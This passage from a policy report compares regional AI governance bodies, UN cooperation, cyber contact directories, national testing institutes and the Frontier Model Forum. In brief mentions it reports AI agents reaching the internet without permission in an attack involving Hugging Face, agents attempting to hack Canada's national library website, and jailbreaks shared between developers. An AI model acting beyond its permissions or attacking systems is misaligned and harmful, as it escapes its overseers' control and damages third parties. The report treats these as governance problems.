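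Once in force, the convention will give its parties modest help in a crisis. They will have to exchange information "as appropriate" about significant risks to human rights, including risks that arise in research or in companies. An accident during a test, like OpenAI's in July, would count as such a risk. But the convention sets no deadline for sharing this information and names no contacts. Parties will also have to give an independent body the power to oversee compliance at home, and will have to report on their measures within two years. The convention provides no court for disputes between parties and no fines for failing to comply.

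The EU will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so delays to the Act also delay the convention's application, at least for high-risk systems in the EU.

### The African Union's strategy

The foreign ministers of the 55 African Union (AU) members endorsed the AU's Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The non-binding strategy covers 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, up to the end of 2026, governments were to write national strategies, set up institutions and raise money. The main projects start in 2027.

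Most of the strategy is about development. Its five focus areas are using AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, attracting investment and cooperating. It advises governments to apply and update existing laws, such as those on data protection, and to fill the gaps. This is sensible for countries where a new AI regulator would compete with hospitals for staff and money.

There is little evidence that the AU's AI strategy has had an effect. Zambia launched a national strategy in November 2024 and Kenya in March 2025, both after the AU's. But Mauritius had one in 2018, and Egypt and Rwanda had theirs before 2024, so African governments were already adopting strategies before the AU did. The AU has little money and depends heavily on outside donors for its programmes. Participants at the 2025 summit in Kigali announced a $60 billion fund, which would change this if it received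 contributions. For now, some of the most visible new computing capacity comes from a company, Cassava Technologies, which is installing Nvidia chips in South Africa and plans to do so in four other African countries.

The African Union (AU) could try to write an AI treaty, but this could take many years. Its members adopted a convention on cyber security and personal data in Malabo in 2014, and it did not have the 15 ratifications it needed until June 2023. If an AI treaty also took nine years, it would take effect in the mid-2030s. The AU's Peace and Security Council has discussed AI several times since 2024, but the AU has no procedure for an AI emergency.

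### ASEAN's guides

ASEAN, which gained its 11th member, Timor-Leste, in October 2025, has the most practical of the voluntary texts. Its digital ministers published the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and a longer guide on generative AI in January 2025. Both are for companies as well as governments.

The 2024 guide takes a company through four tasks:

1. Decide who inside the company is responsible for AI.
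2. Decide how closely people need to supervise each system, according to how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Manage the data, the model and its testing.
4. Tell users about the system and give them a way to complain.

Under this approach, a shop can let its system recommend clothes without human review, but a hospital should have a doctor confirm its system's diagnosis. The four tasks closely follow a framework that Singapore published in 2019 and revised in 2020. The generative AI guide also draws on Singapore's work, and recommends that companies report incidents. It names no ASEAN body to receive these reports, because none currently does so. ASEAN's regional computer emergency team, in Singapore, deals with cyber attacks in general.

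In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders backed an AI Safety Network to connect specialists in the member states. The network could become useful for shared testing in Southeast Asian languages, though it has no power over companies.

The Grok deepfakes of January 2026 have been the clearest test so far. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot within a day of each other, and the Philippines soon followed. All three restored access within weeks, after assurances from Grok's developer. They acted under national law and made no visible use of the ASEAN guides. They also acted faster than the EU, which opened its investigation about two weeks after the first block.

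Members are starting to go beyond the guides. In December 2025, Vietnam's parliament passed a binding AI law that sorts systems by risk. It took effect in March 2026. The guides remain more useful to companies and to governments that have no such law.

### Latin America and the Caribbean

Latin America has no organisation that can legislate for the region, so ministers meet and make non-binding agreements. About 20 governments adopted the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI in October 2023, with support from UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank. A year later, in Montevideo, they agreed on a roadmap for joint work.

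The region's best evidence of practical cooperation is Latam-GPT, an open language model that Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched in February 2026. Researchers adapted it to the region with data from institutions in many countries. It cost only about $550,000 because they started from an existing open model, an approach the UN's Panel later recommended. Latam-GPT is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so its value will depend on whether schools and ministries find uses that require local knowledge.

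The Caribbean has no regional AI framework yet, only a call for one. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental body in Trinidad, held the first Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Forum in July 2026 with the University of the West Indies and an AI innovation centre. The CTU's deputy head, Nigel Cassimire, asked for "standards that fit our scale", protection for citizens, training that keeps talented people in the region, and finance to turn pilot projects into lasting ones, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026).

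At the forum, a Caribbean AI Task Force also launched a report with recommendations for regional policy. Its chair, Craig Ramlal, who had sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, argued that the islands have small markets individually but together have the scale to develop harmonised policies.

The case for pooling expertise is strong, because an island with 100,000 people cannot employ a team to test models, but 15 governments could share one. The case for bargaining together is weaker, because the Caribbean Community's full members have fewer than 20 million people between them, more than half of them in Haiti. Together they could negotiate better contracts, but they probably could not make a large developer change its product. The CTU also cannot turn the recommendations into law, so each government would have to adopt them separately.

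### Why the bodies differ

Much of the difference is legal. EU members have given shared institutions the power to make laws that the EU's courts can enforce. The AU and ASEAN have no such power over companies, and ASEAN's members decide by consensus and avoid interfering in one another's affairs.

The size of the market matters too, but population is a poor measure of it. ASEAN has nearly 700 million people and Africa about 1.5 billion, compared with 450 million in the EU, but the EU's economy is about five times the size of ASEAN's. A company that breaks the AI Act risks losing access to the whole EU market, while in Southeast Asia or Africa it would face a separate regulator in each country. Some of these national markets are still large enough to matter. Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of WhatsApp users' data. Meta warned in court that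 it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but it stayed.

Whether members build or import AI has a less obvious effect. Importers have a reason to want strict rules, since foreign companies would bear most of the cost, but they also worry that these companies will withhold their products. Several importers also compete for investment. Malaysia, for example, has attracted many data centres. Members that build AI have their own reasons to resist strict rules. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The EU imports most of its frontier AI, but its own AI industry is large enough to lobby against the Act, which helps to explain the delays of 2026.

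### Do other regions copy the EU?

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law as positioning Europe "to play a leading role globally". The idea behind this is the "Brussels effect", a term that Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School introduced in 2012. She argued that EU rules spread either because governments copy them or because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. Companies do this only if the EU market is too valuable to leave and the product is hard to split into versions.

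Several governments have borrowed from the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes special duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health and hiring, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that bans some uses of AI and regulates high-risk ones. In September 2025, Peru issued rules with the same two categories. Chile's bill and Vietnam's law also sort systems by risk.

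Other countries' AI laws may sort systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, without having copied it, because regulators sorted medicines and machines by risk long before the Act. Similar laws are also often milder. The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea also started applying its rules nearly two years before the EU will apply its own to high-risk systems, so Korean regulators cannot yet draw on European experience with those rules.

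Other regional organisations have copied very little from the EU. Reuters reported in October 2023 that EU officials had toured Asian capitals to encourage governments to follow the EU's approach, while ASEAN was drafting a voluntary, business-friendly guide. ASEAN took its model from Singapore. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and Canada's bill on high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025 when parliament was suspended. The US federal government openly opposes the EU's approach.

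Evidence about companies is mixed as well. In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that large American companies were particularly likely to apply the EU's rules for high-risk systems elsewhere. Nobody can test this until those rules apply. There is some evidence that EU rules for frontier models have effects elsewhere. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so the tests it runs for the AI Office also benefit users outside the EU. However, the Code of Practice drew heavily on safety policies that the leading developers already had, so these companies also influenced the EU's approach.

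Companies can also split their products more easily than the theory assumes. In 2024 Meta decided not to release image-processing models in the EU, and wrote licences that deny European companies the right to use them. Other developers have launched features months later in Europe than elsewhere. Law firms outside Europe do advise clients on the Act. In Colombia, for example, OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) explains the draft reporting form. Such advice shows that exporters need to know EU law, but not that they apply it at home.

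On balance, the EU has given national lawmakers terms and a basic structure for AI laws, especially in Latin America and parts of Asia, but other regions mostly do not copy it. Its influence may weaken now that it has postponed its own rules for high-risk AI, because governments that want to wait can cite the delay as a precedent.

### Comparison of the regional texts

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except that the number of ratifications is from late October.

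| Body and text | Legal force and status | Rules | Capacity | Crises | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Binding on companies; partly in force, complete in August 2028 | Bans, duties by level of risk, fines | Shared supercomputers; controlled environments for trying out new systems | Incident reports to the AI Office; high-risk reports probably from December 2027 | OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack; American developers signed the Code of Practice |
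| Council of Europe: Framework Convention | Binding once in force; one of the five ratifications it needs | Human rights duties for public authorities, flexible ones for companies | Encouragement to help other states follow it | Exchange of information, with no deadline | Little before it enters into force |
| African Union: Continental AI Strategy | Voluntary; first phase ends in 2026 | Advice on national laws | Goals for skills, data and computing power, mostly without funding | No AI procedure | Some national strategies followed it, but others came earlier |
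| ASEAN: two guides | Voluntary; in use since 2024 and 2025 | Practical advice for companies and governments | Planned links between safety specialists | Advice to report incidents, but no regional recipient | Few visible effects; Vietnam passed its own binding law |
| Latin American ministers: Santiago Declaration and Montevideo roadmap | Voluntary | Shared ethical principles | Joint work under the roadmap; Latam-GPT is a separate project | None | Cooperation among governments; national bills owe more to the EU |
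| Caribbean Telecommunications Union: proposed framework | No agreed text yet | Recommendations from a task force | Proposals for training and finance | None | Too early to tell |

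## How do the UN and regional organisations work together?

The UN Charter's rules for regional organisations cover only their work on peace and security. On most AI matters, such as training, standards and product safety, the UN and regional bodies work together through looser arrangements. The best evidence of how this works comes from cyber security, where regional bodies had lists of emergency contacts years before the UN did.

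### What the Charter covers

Chapter VIII of the UN Charter (Articles 52 to 54) requires members of a regional body to try to settle local disputes through that body before taking them to the Security Council. The body must get the Council's authorisation for enforcement action and keep the Council fully informed of what it is doing or planning to maintain peace and security.

If two West African states accused each other of attacks with AI-guided drones, they should first try to settle the dispute through ECOWAS, the region's economic and political bloc. If ECOWAS wanted to send troops to shut down a dangerous data centre, it would need the UN Security Council's permission. In practice, the rules are looser for economic pressure. The EU has imposed sanctions on Russian, Chinese and North Korean hackers since 2020 without asking the Security Council.

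Very little AI policy concerns peace and security, the subject of Chapter VIII of the UN Charter. The chapter does not help a government decide how to test a hospital's chatbot, for example. Even at a ministerial meeting on AI held by the African Union's Peace and Security Council in April 2026, ministers also considered public administration and economic planning, according to *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026) from ENA, Ethiopia's state news agency.

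Three other arrangements fill most of the gap:

- **Observer status.** The General Assembly lets regional organisations such as the African Union and ASEAN attend its meetings and speak, but not vote. Since 2011 the EU has also been able to present proposals and reply to criticism.
- **Cooperation agreements.** ASEAN and the UN, for example, declared a partnership in 2011 and have since worked from joint multi-year plans. These set out topics for joint work and create no rules for companies.
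- **UN regional commissions.** The UN has five of these, for Africa (ECA), Western Asia (ESCWA), Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), and Europe (UNECE). They are part of the UN and do research, training and regional meetings.

The UN's regional commissions are easy to confuse with regional organisations. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) and the African Union are both based in Addis Ababa, but only the African Union can adopt a policy on behalf of African states.

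### Five relations between the UN and regional bodies

The UN consults regional organisations. The League of Arab States, for example, helped run a consultation in May 2026 for the July Dialogue. The UN doesn't have to follow the advice it receives, so a consultation is worth the effort only if that advice can change the result.

**Regional organisations carry out UN texts.** In 2018 ASEAN's members endorsed the UN's 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and they later drew up a checklist for applying them. Regional organisations also offer guidance and training suited to local conditions, according to Digital Watch's *The role of regional organizations in strengthening cybersecurity and stability*. The UN's own regional commissions do similar work. In July 2026 the Economic Commission for Africa presented a digital roadmap for Africa up to 2035, based on a General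 Assembly resolution from December 2025 (ECA, 2026). The plans include a common reporting framework that covers AI, but it is too early to know whether ministries will use it.

**Regional organisations speak for their members.** At the Global Mechanism's first session in March 2026, Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, endorsed a statement that Solomon Islands gave for the Pacific Islands Forum, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Endorsing a shared statement lets a tiny delegation take a position on subjects for which it has no specialist. It saves larger states less time. The Netherlands, for example, endorsed the EU's statement at the same session and then gave its own.

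**Regional organisations try out rules first.** An OSCE document in UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal describes them as "incubators" of UN recommendations on cyber security. The contact directories are the main example.

**Regional organisations compete with the UN.** In 2001 the Council of Europe opened a convention on cybercrime that states from any region can join. Russia never joined it, and in 2019 led a successful push for a UN treaty on the same subject, against the votes of the United States and EU members. The General Assembly adopted the UN treaty, which borrows a good deal from the older convention, in December 2024, so governments can now choose either text or both. The Council of Europe's AI convention could face a similar rival. Supporters of a UN text could argue that the convention covers only a small group of states, a criticism that Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*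 makes of existing frameworks in general.

### Cyber contact directories, the best-tested case

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members in Europe, Central Asia and North America, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. In December 2013 they agreed on a first set of cyber confidence-building measures, which established official points of contact, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. The Organization of American States (OAS) and the ASEAN Regional Forum, which has 27 members including China, Russia and the United States and deals with security, later set up networks of contacts too. The UN's directory of contacts opened in May 2024, more than ten years after the OSCE's decision.

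Government experts at the UN recommended in June 2013 that states exchange information on national contacts (Dominioni, 2023), and the OSCE then put the idea into practice. In *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, Dominioni later studied the existing directories to draw lessons for a global one.

A state names its contacts separately in the UN directory and in each regional one, but can name the same people. Two of the proposals for the UN directory, one of them Russian, recommended using the same people, according to *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* by PIR Center, a Russian research institute. An official who already handles messages in the OSCE network would then need little extra training for the UN one.

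The UN and the regional organisations keep overlapping contact lists. The United States and Canada belong to the UN and all three regional organisations, so each may have to update four lists when a contact changes jobs, and one wrong entry could delay a warning. This is a bigger problem for small foreign ministries than for large ones, for which it is a nuisance.

About 80 of the UN's 193 members, nearly all of them in Africa, the Middle East and the Pacific, belong to none of the three regional organisations. ECOWAS and CICA, an Asian security forum, have also adopted cyber confidence-building measures, according to a study by the Berlin research group interface, so somewhat fewer states lack regional measures. The UN directory is most valuable to those states, but some may not have joined it. By February 2025, 116 countries had joined, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025),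 and 77 had not.

Naming a contact is easier than keeping the network in use. An OSCE official reported that 98% of members had named at least one contact. OSCE staff keep the network active with regular communication checks, study visits and annual meetings, but fewer states attend than belong to it. The fifth annual meeting brought together 69 experts from 41 states, according to the OSCE. At a later meeting, participants were still discussing how to raise awareness of the existing channels, the OSCE reported.

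The network also has to work between governments that distrust each other. One project to strengthen it therefore included visits between states that are not "like-minded", according to Cybil Portal, a database of cyber training projects. A directory can help officials clear up a misunderstanding, but it cannot stop a deliberate attack. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States later blamed Russia, which was in the OSCE along with Ukraine.

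Governments rarely publish the messages they exchange through the directories, so it is harder to find out how often these have calmed a real dispute. The interface study set out to map how states carry out these measures in six organisations because there was little research on the subject. The OSCE's experience is good evidence that contacts in an AI network need to meet and practise, but weak evidence that the network will work in a crisis.

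### The regional consultations for the 2026 Dialogue

The Co-Chairs of the July Dialogue began consultations in January 2026. Three UN regional commissions held meetings for it, according to ESCWA's *The 2nd Interregional Dialogue on Digital Cooperation* (2026):

| Date | Region | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April, Addis Ababa | Africa | ECA, in collaboration with ESCWA |
| 19 May, hosted by Egypt | Arab states | ESCWA, with the League of Arab States |
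| 26 May, online | Latin America and the Caribbean | ECLAC, with Costa Rica and UN offices |

ESCWA lists no equivalent meeting by the commissions for Europe or for Asia and the Pacific, although more than half the world's people live in Asia. People there could still contribute in writing, and many did.

Regional organisations had a fairly small part in these meetings. ECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* lists, among the speakers in Addis Ababa, officials from four African governments and one official from the African Union Commission, who spoke at the closing. Participants produced an Addis Ababa Declaration as a contribution to the Dialogue. It is evidence of what they wanted, but the African Union's members did not negotiate it as a common position.

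UNESCO and CAF, the Latin American development bank, gathered ministers and senior officials in Santo Domingo in June for a third summit on AI ethics, according to Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Separately, 30 civil society organisations from ten countries sent the Dialogue a joint position based partly on the region's Santiago and Montevideo declarations. Their first request was for international cooperation to support "technological sovereignty" (Globethics, 2026).

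The Co-Chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Some of the regions' priorities clearly appear in the summary's four points of convergence. The African meeting's aims included closing capacity gaps and making countries' policies work together. The Co-Chairs likewise called for capacity rather than access alone, and for "interoperable approaches". But governments in every region were asking for capacity-building, so the regional meetings may have made little difference to that point.

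Sovereignty was an aim of the African meeting and the first request of the Latin American groups, but the word does not appear in the four points as the UN Innovation Network reproduces them. This is probably because governments mean different things by it. Some want control over their own data and computing power, while others use the word to resist outside criticism of how they treat their citizens.

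Participants at a meeting in Geneva after the Dialogue complained that some consultations left little room for discussion and that they could not tell how organisers had used their contributions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. A simple remedy would be for the organisers of the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, to publish a table of the main regional requests with the Co-Chairs' response to each. This would not require a change to the Dialogue's mandate.

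The new Co-Chairs, appointed on 16 October, are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They could start by asking ESCAP to hold the Asian and Pacific consultation that was missing in 2026.

### An illustration: one testing method at three levels

Testing AI models is a good candidate for shared work. At a UN workshop in 2024, Yik Chan Chin of Beijing Normal University said that classifying risks and evaluating models were the most important issues to address globally, according to Digital Watch's *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance* (2024). She added that countries currently do both differently. The following example and its numbers are hypothetical.

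1. **Global.** Governments agree at the UN on a method for testing medical chatbots. Testers must ask at least 500 questions in each language, have doctors mark the dangerous answers, and publish the results in a standard format.

2. **Regional.** The East African Community, a bloc of eight countries, adapts the method. Its specialists write questions in Swahili about malaria, snakebites and the medicines that local clinics stock. They test one chatbot and find 4 dangerous answers in English (0.8%) and 20 in Swahili (4%).

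3. **National.** Each health ministry decides what to do with the results. Kenya allows no more than 1% dangerous answers in any language that patients will use, so it refuses to buy the chatbot. Tanzania lets clinics use it if a nurse checks every answer.

The two ministries reach different decisions from the same evidence, and neither has to pay for a full test. The developer responds to one report instead of eight. If a Tanzanian nurse later finds a new kind of error, the regional team can add a question about it and tell the UN group that maintains the method.

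The regional step is the weak point, because someone has to pay the doctors and translators, and the eight governments have to trust a team that may be based in another country. If they do not trust it, each will repeat the test and most of the savings will be lost.

### Which level should do what?

The example follows the principle of subsidiarity, under which a task belongs at the lowest level able to do it. Under EU law, where the EU shares a power with its member states, it may act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do better because of the scale or effects of the action. National parliaments can object to a proposal they think fails this test. The UN has no such procedure, although the Charter's instruction to try regional bodies first in local disputes is a similar idea.

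| Task | Lowest level able to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether pupils may use chatbots in class | National or local | Schools differ, and the effects mostly stay within the country |
| Writing test questions in a language that several countries share | Regional | Each country would otherwise do the same work |
| Defining an AI incident for international warnings | Global | The sender and the recipient must mean the same thing |
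| Testing whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon | A few national institutes, which share results widely | Most governments and regional bodies lack the experts and access |

Subsidiarity does not settle every argument, because governments can disagree about whether a country is able to do a task itself. If a country is unable to test chatbots only because it cannot afford three engineers, paying for them may be better than moving the work to a regional office. But money would not stop people elsewhere in the world from misusing a model, because even a competent national regulator cannot control what happens abroad.

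### Regions without strong bodies

This system arguably works best for Europe. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that African states will keep negotiating individually with powerful blocs unless they have a binding common framework based on the African Union's AI strategy. South Asia is in an even weaker position. Its regional organisation, SAARC, has not held a summit since 2014, largely because of the conflict between India and Pakistan. Regional organisations can also lose members, as ECOWAS did when Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left in January 2025.

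Research ICT Africa also suggests that African delegations could bring a coordinated position to the Dialogue, using the African Union's strategy as a reference. This would be quicker than creating a binding framework. They could do it for the May 2027 session, perhaps on just two or three points, such as language testing and access to computing power.

UN regional commissions can partly make up for a weak regional body because they have permanent staff and can invite every government in the region, but they cannot commit those governments to anything. ESCWA acknowledges large differences in the regions' capacities and readiness, and its July session to connect the five commissions' work lasted only 45 minutes. Regional routes should therefore remain optional, so that a country whose neighbours cannot agree can still join a UN test, training programme or alert system directly.

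### Who is responsible when several levels share a task?

Adding levels of governance can make it harder to know who should act. Research ICT Africa notes that UNESCO, the OECD and the ITU already have overlapping AI programmes, and that governments and companies can choose the forum that suits them best. The UN has not solved this problem among its own agencies. According to the UN transcript, UNESCO's Maria Gabriel told the Dialogue that only 87 of 623 AI capacity-building initiatives (14%) involved more than one UN entity. Some projects need only one agency, so the figure does not prove duplication, but regional bodies may have to deal with many UN offices separately.

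UN officials want the Dialogue to complement existing initiatives without centralising them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. This makes the Dialogue easier for governments to accept, but it leaves nobody responsible for deciding who does what.

Governments can reduce the confusion by naming one body for each task. In the chatbot example, the UN group would be responsible for the method, the regional team for the quality of the Swahili questions, and the health ministry for the decision to buy. A patient who received dangerous advice would complain to a national authority, which could not pass the complaint on to Geneva or the regional office. For urgent warnings, a state should have to notify only one coordinator, who would pass the message to the contacts in the other directories. Otherwise officials may spend the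 first hours of an incident deciding which list to use.

Clear roles for the UN and regional organisations would not help much where a government ignores its own rules. Research ICT Africa points out that some African states both regulate AI and use it in ways that undermine democracy, and it calls for independent national oversight bodies. A regional organisation can recommend such bodies, but its member states would have to create them and accept rulings against their own governments.

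## What do research institutes and companies contribute?

Governments depend on outsiders for much of what they know about AI. Research institutes brief diplomats, test models, draft proposals and keep experts from rival countries in contact. Companies know the most about their own systems and are often the only ones who can change or withdraw them.

### UN research institutes

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, publishes studies and runs exercises and training for diplomats. Small delegations probably gain the most, because their ministries have few specialists. At the Global Mechanism's July session, a youth representative praised a UNIDIR fellowship for women that brings young technical experts into national delegations, according to the UN's automatic transcript.

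The rules for the UN's contact directory are probably the best example of UNIDIR's influence on an official text. In 2023 UNIDIR published a study which found that entries in existing directories go out of date. Governments agreed on the UN directory's rules that July and included regular tests of the contacts. The OSCE already ran such tests, so UNIDIR may only have spread an idea that diplomats could have found elsewhere.

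The UN University, a group of research institutes with its headquarters in Tokyo, also publishes on AI policy, but it is harder to identify a text that its research changed. Its most concrete role so far is administrative, since it employs the staff who help the Panel with drafting.

### The network of national AI institutes

National AI safety and security institutes test models for their governments. Ten members work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES): Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (NAAIMES, 2026). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices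 on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

The network has run three joint tests:

1. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that the teams recorded choices such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, so that they could see how these choices affected the scores.

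2. In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and automatic marking did not always match human judgement.

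3. In July 2025 the same three countries led a test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security, as described in Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The testers cared more about finding good methods than about ranking the models.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for independent evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, how to bring out a model's full ability and which records to keep. If evaluators in Nairobi and Tokyo both follow it, each can use the other's results without repeating the tests.

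There is no public sign that a joint test has changed an official decision. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The network could follow that advice by testing a model that several member governments are about to buy. Individual institutes have had more visible effects, though mostly on companies. In July 2025, for example, America's CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers it was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day.

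### Think tanks

Expert advice recently helped change a bill in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, and then convened a working group of AI experts. State senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53, to require the largest developers to publish safety information, according to his statement *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

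This is a state law, but most of the leading American developers are in California. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that how the state applies the law will affect AI governance around the world (Ziosi 2026). Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group and is one of the report's many contributors, so Carnegie is partly assessing his advice.

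Think tanks have had less success with UN texts. For instance, the Geneva summary does not mention Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap for the Dialogue. The Dialogue had no text for experts to amend, whereas Newsom had a bill to sign or veto. The 2027 consultations on common understandings will give think tanks a better opportunity.

### Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western experts

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts "Track II". Participants cannot commit their governments, but they can test ideas that officials would find risky to raise, and many brief officials at home.

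The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together scientists such as Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March 2024 they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A broader Track II project by Globethics included experts from several regions and paid particular attention to harms that already affect poorer countries.

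Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua have also held talks on AI and security, including limits on its military use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks may have contributed, but American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI directly that year, and outsiders cannot tell which discussions influenced the statement. Track II talks are easier to justify as an inexpensive backup, because experts can keep meeting when official talks stop.

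### What companies know and can do

Developers hold the test results, the records of how people use their models and the models themselves. They can also act quickly and without a government order, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026. It delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and at one point it paused training, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

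But companies do not always notice incidents first. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June, and told the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce saw similarities with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. OpenAI then briefed Canadian officials.

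Even companies often have incomplete information about AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* recounts that experts at a closed meeting in London in December 2025 discussed how confidentiality clauses usually prevent a model's developer and the businesses that use it from seeing each other's data. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the original model, in a supplier's changes to it or in the way the hospital set it up. Each party can blame the others, and none has all the records. Buyers could reduce this problem by insisting on a clause that opens the records after a serious incident.

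### The Frontier Model Forum

The most developed arrangement for sharing information between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the six signed a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

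- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as a group that is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities of concern, such as helping people make weapons, hacking, or acting without human control

Members may use the information only for safety and security. For example, if Anthropic finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can send the prompt to the other five members. Google may then try the prompt on Gemini, train Gemini to refuse it and look for users who have already tried it, but it may not use the prompt to make Gemini a better commercial product.

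Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it has not published the number of exchanges or an example of an attack they stopped. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced in April 2026 that they would also use the Forum to share information on Chinese efforts to steal their technology. This protects the companies' profits as well as public safety, because a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

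The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of the agreement. When OpenAI staff saw in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, they could have warned the other members, because the third category includes model autonomy, but nothing required them to. Hugging Face is not a member, so a warning through the Forum would not have reached it directly.

The Forum wants to admit other developers and is still exploring how to share information with governments. The law is one obstacle to sharing. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked the US Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law. Export controls could matter a good deal if the Forum wants to warn a foreign government about the details of a dangerous capability.

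*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chip designer Nvidia, announced plans in August 2026 for a second exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It could reach companies outside the Forum, but the two exchanges would need to pass urgent warnings to each other.

### Voluntary sharing and legal duties

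| Who receives the information | What companies share | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Other Forum members | Flaws, threats and capabilities of concern | Voluntary |
| US government | Information and access for testing, under separate agreements | Voluntary |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Legal, for large developers |
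| EU AI Office | Serious incidents and technical documentation | Legal |
| UN bodies | Statements and written submissions | Voluntary |

California's summaries are due every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They could reveal dangers in models the public has never seen. State officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The list does not include foreign governments, and the public cannot obtain the reports under the state's public records law. A country such as Barbados would therefore depend on Washington to pass on a warning.

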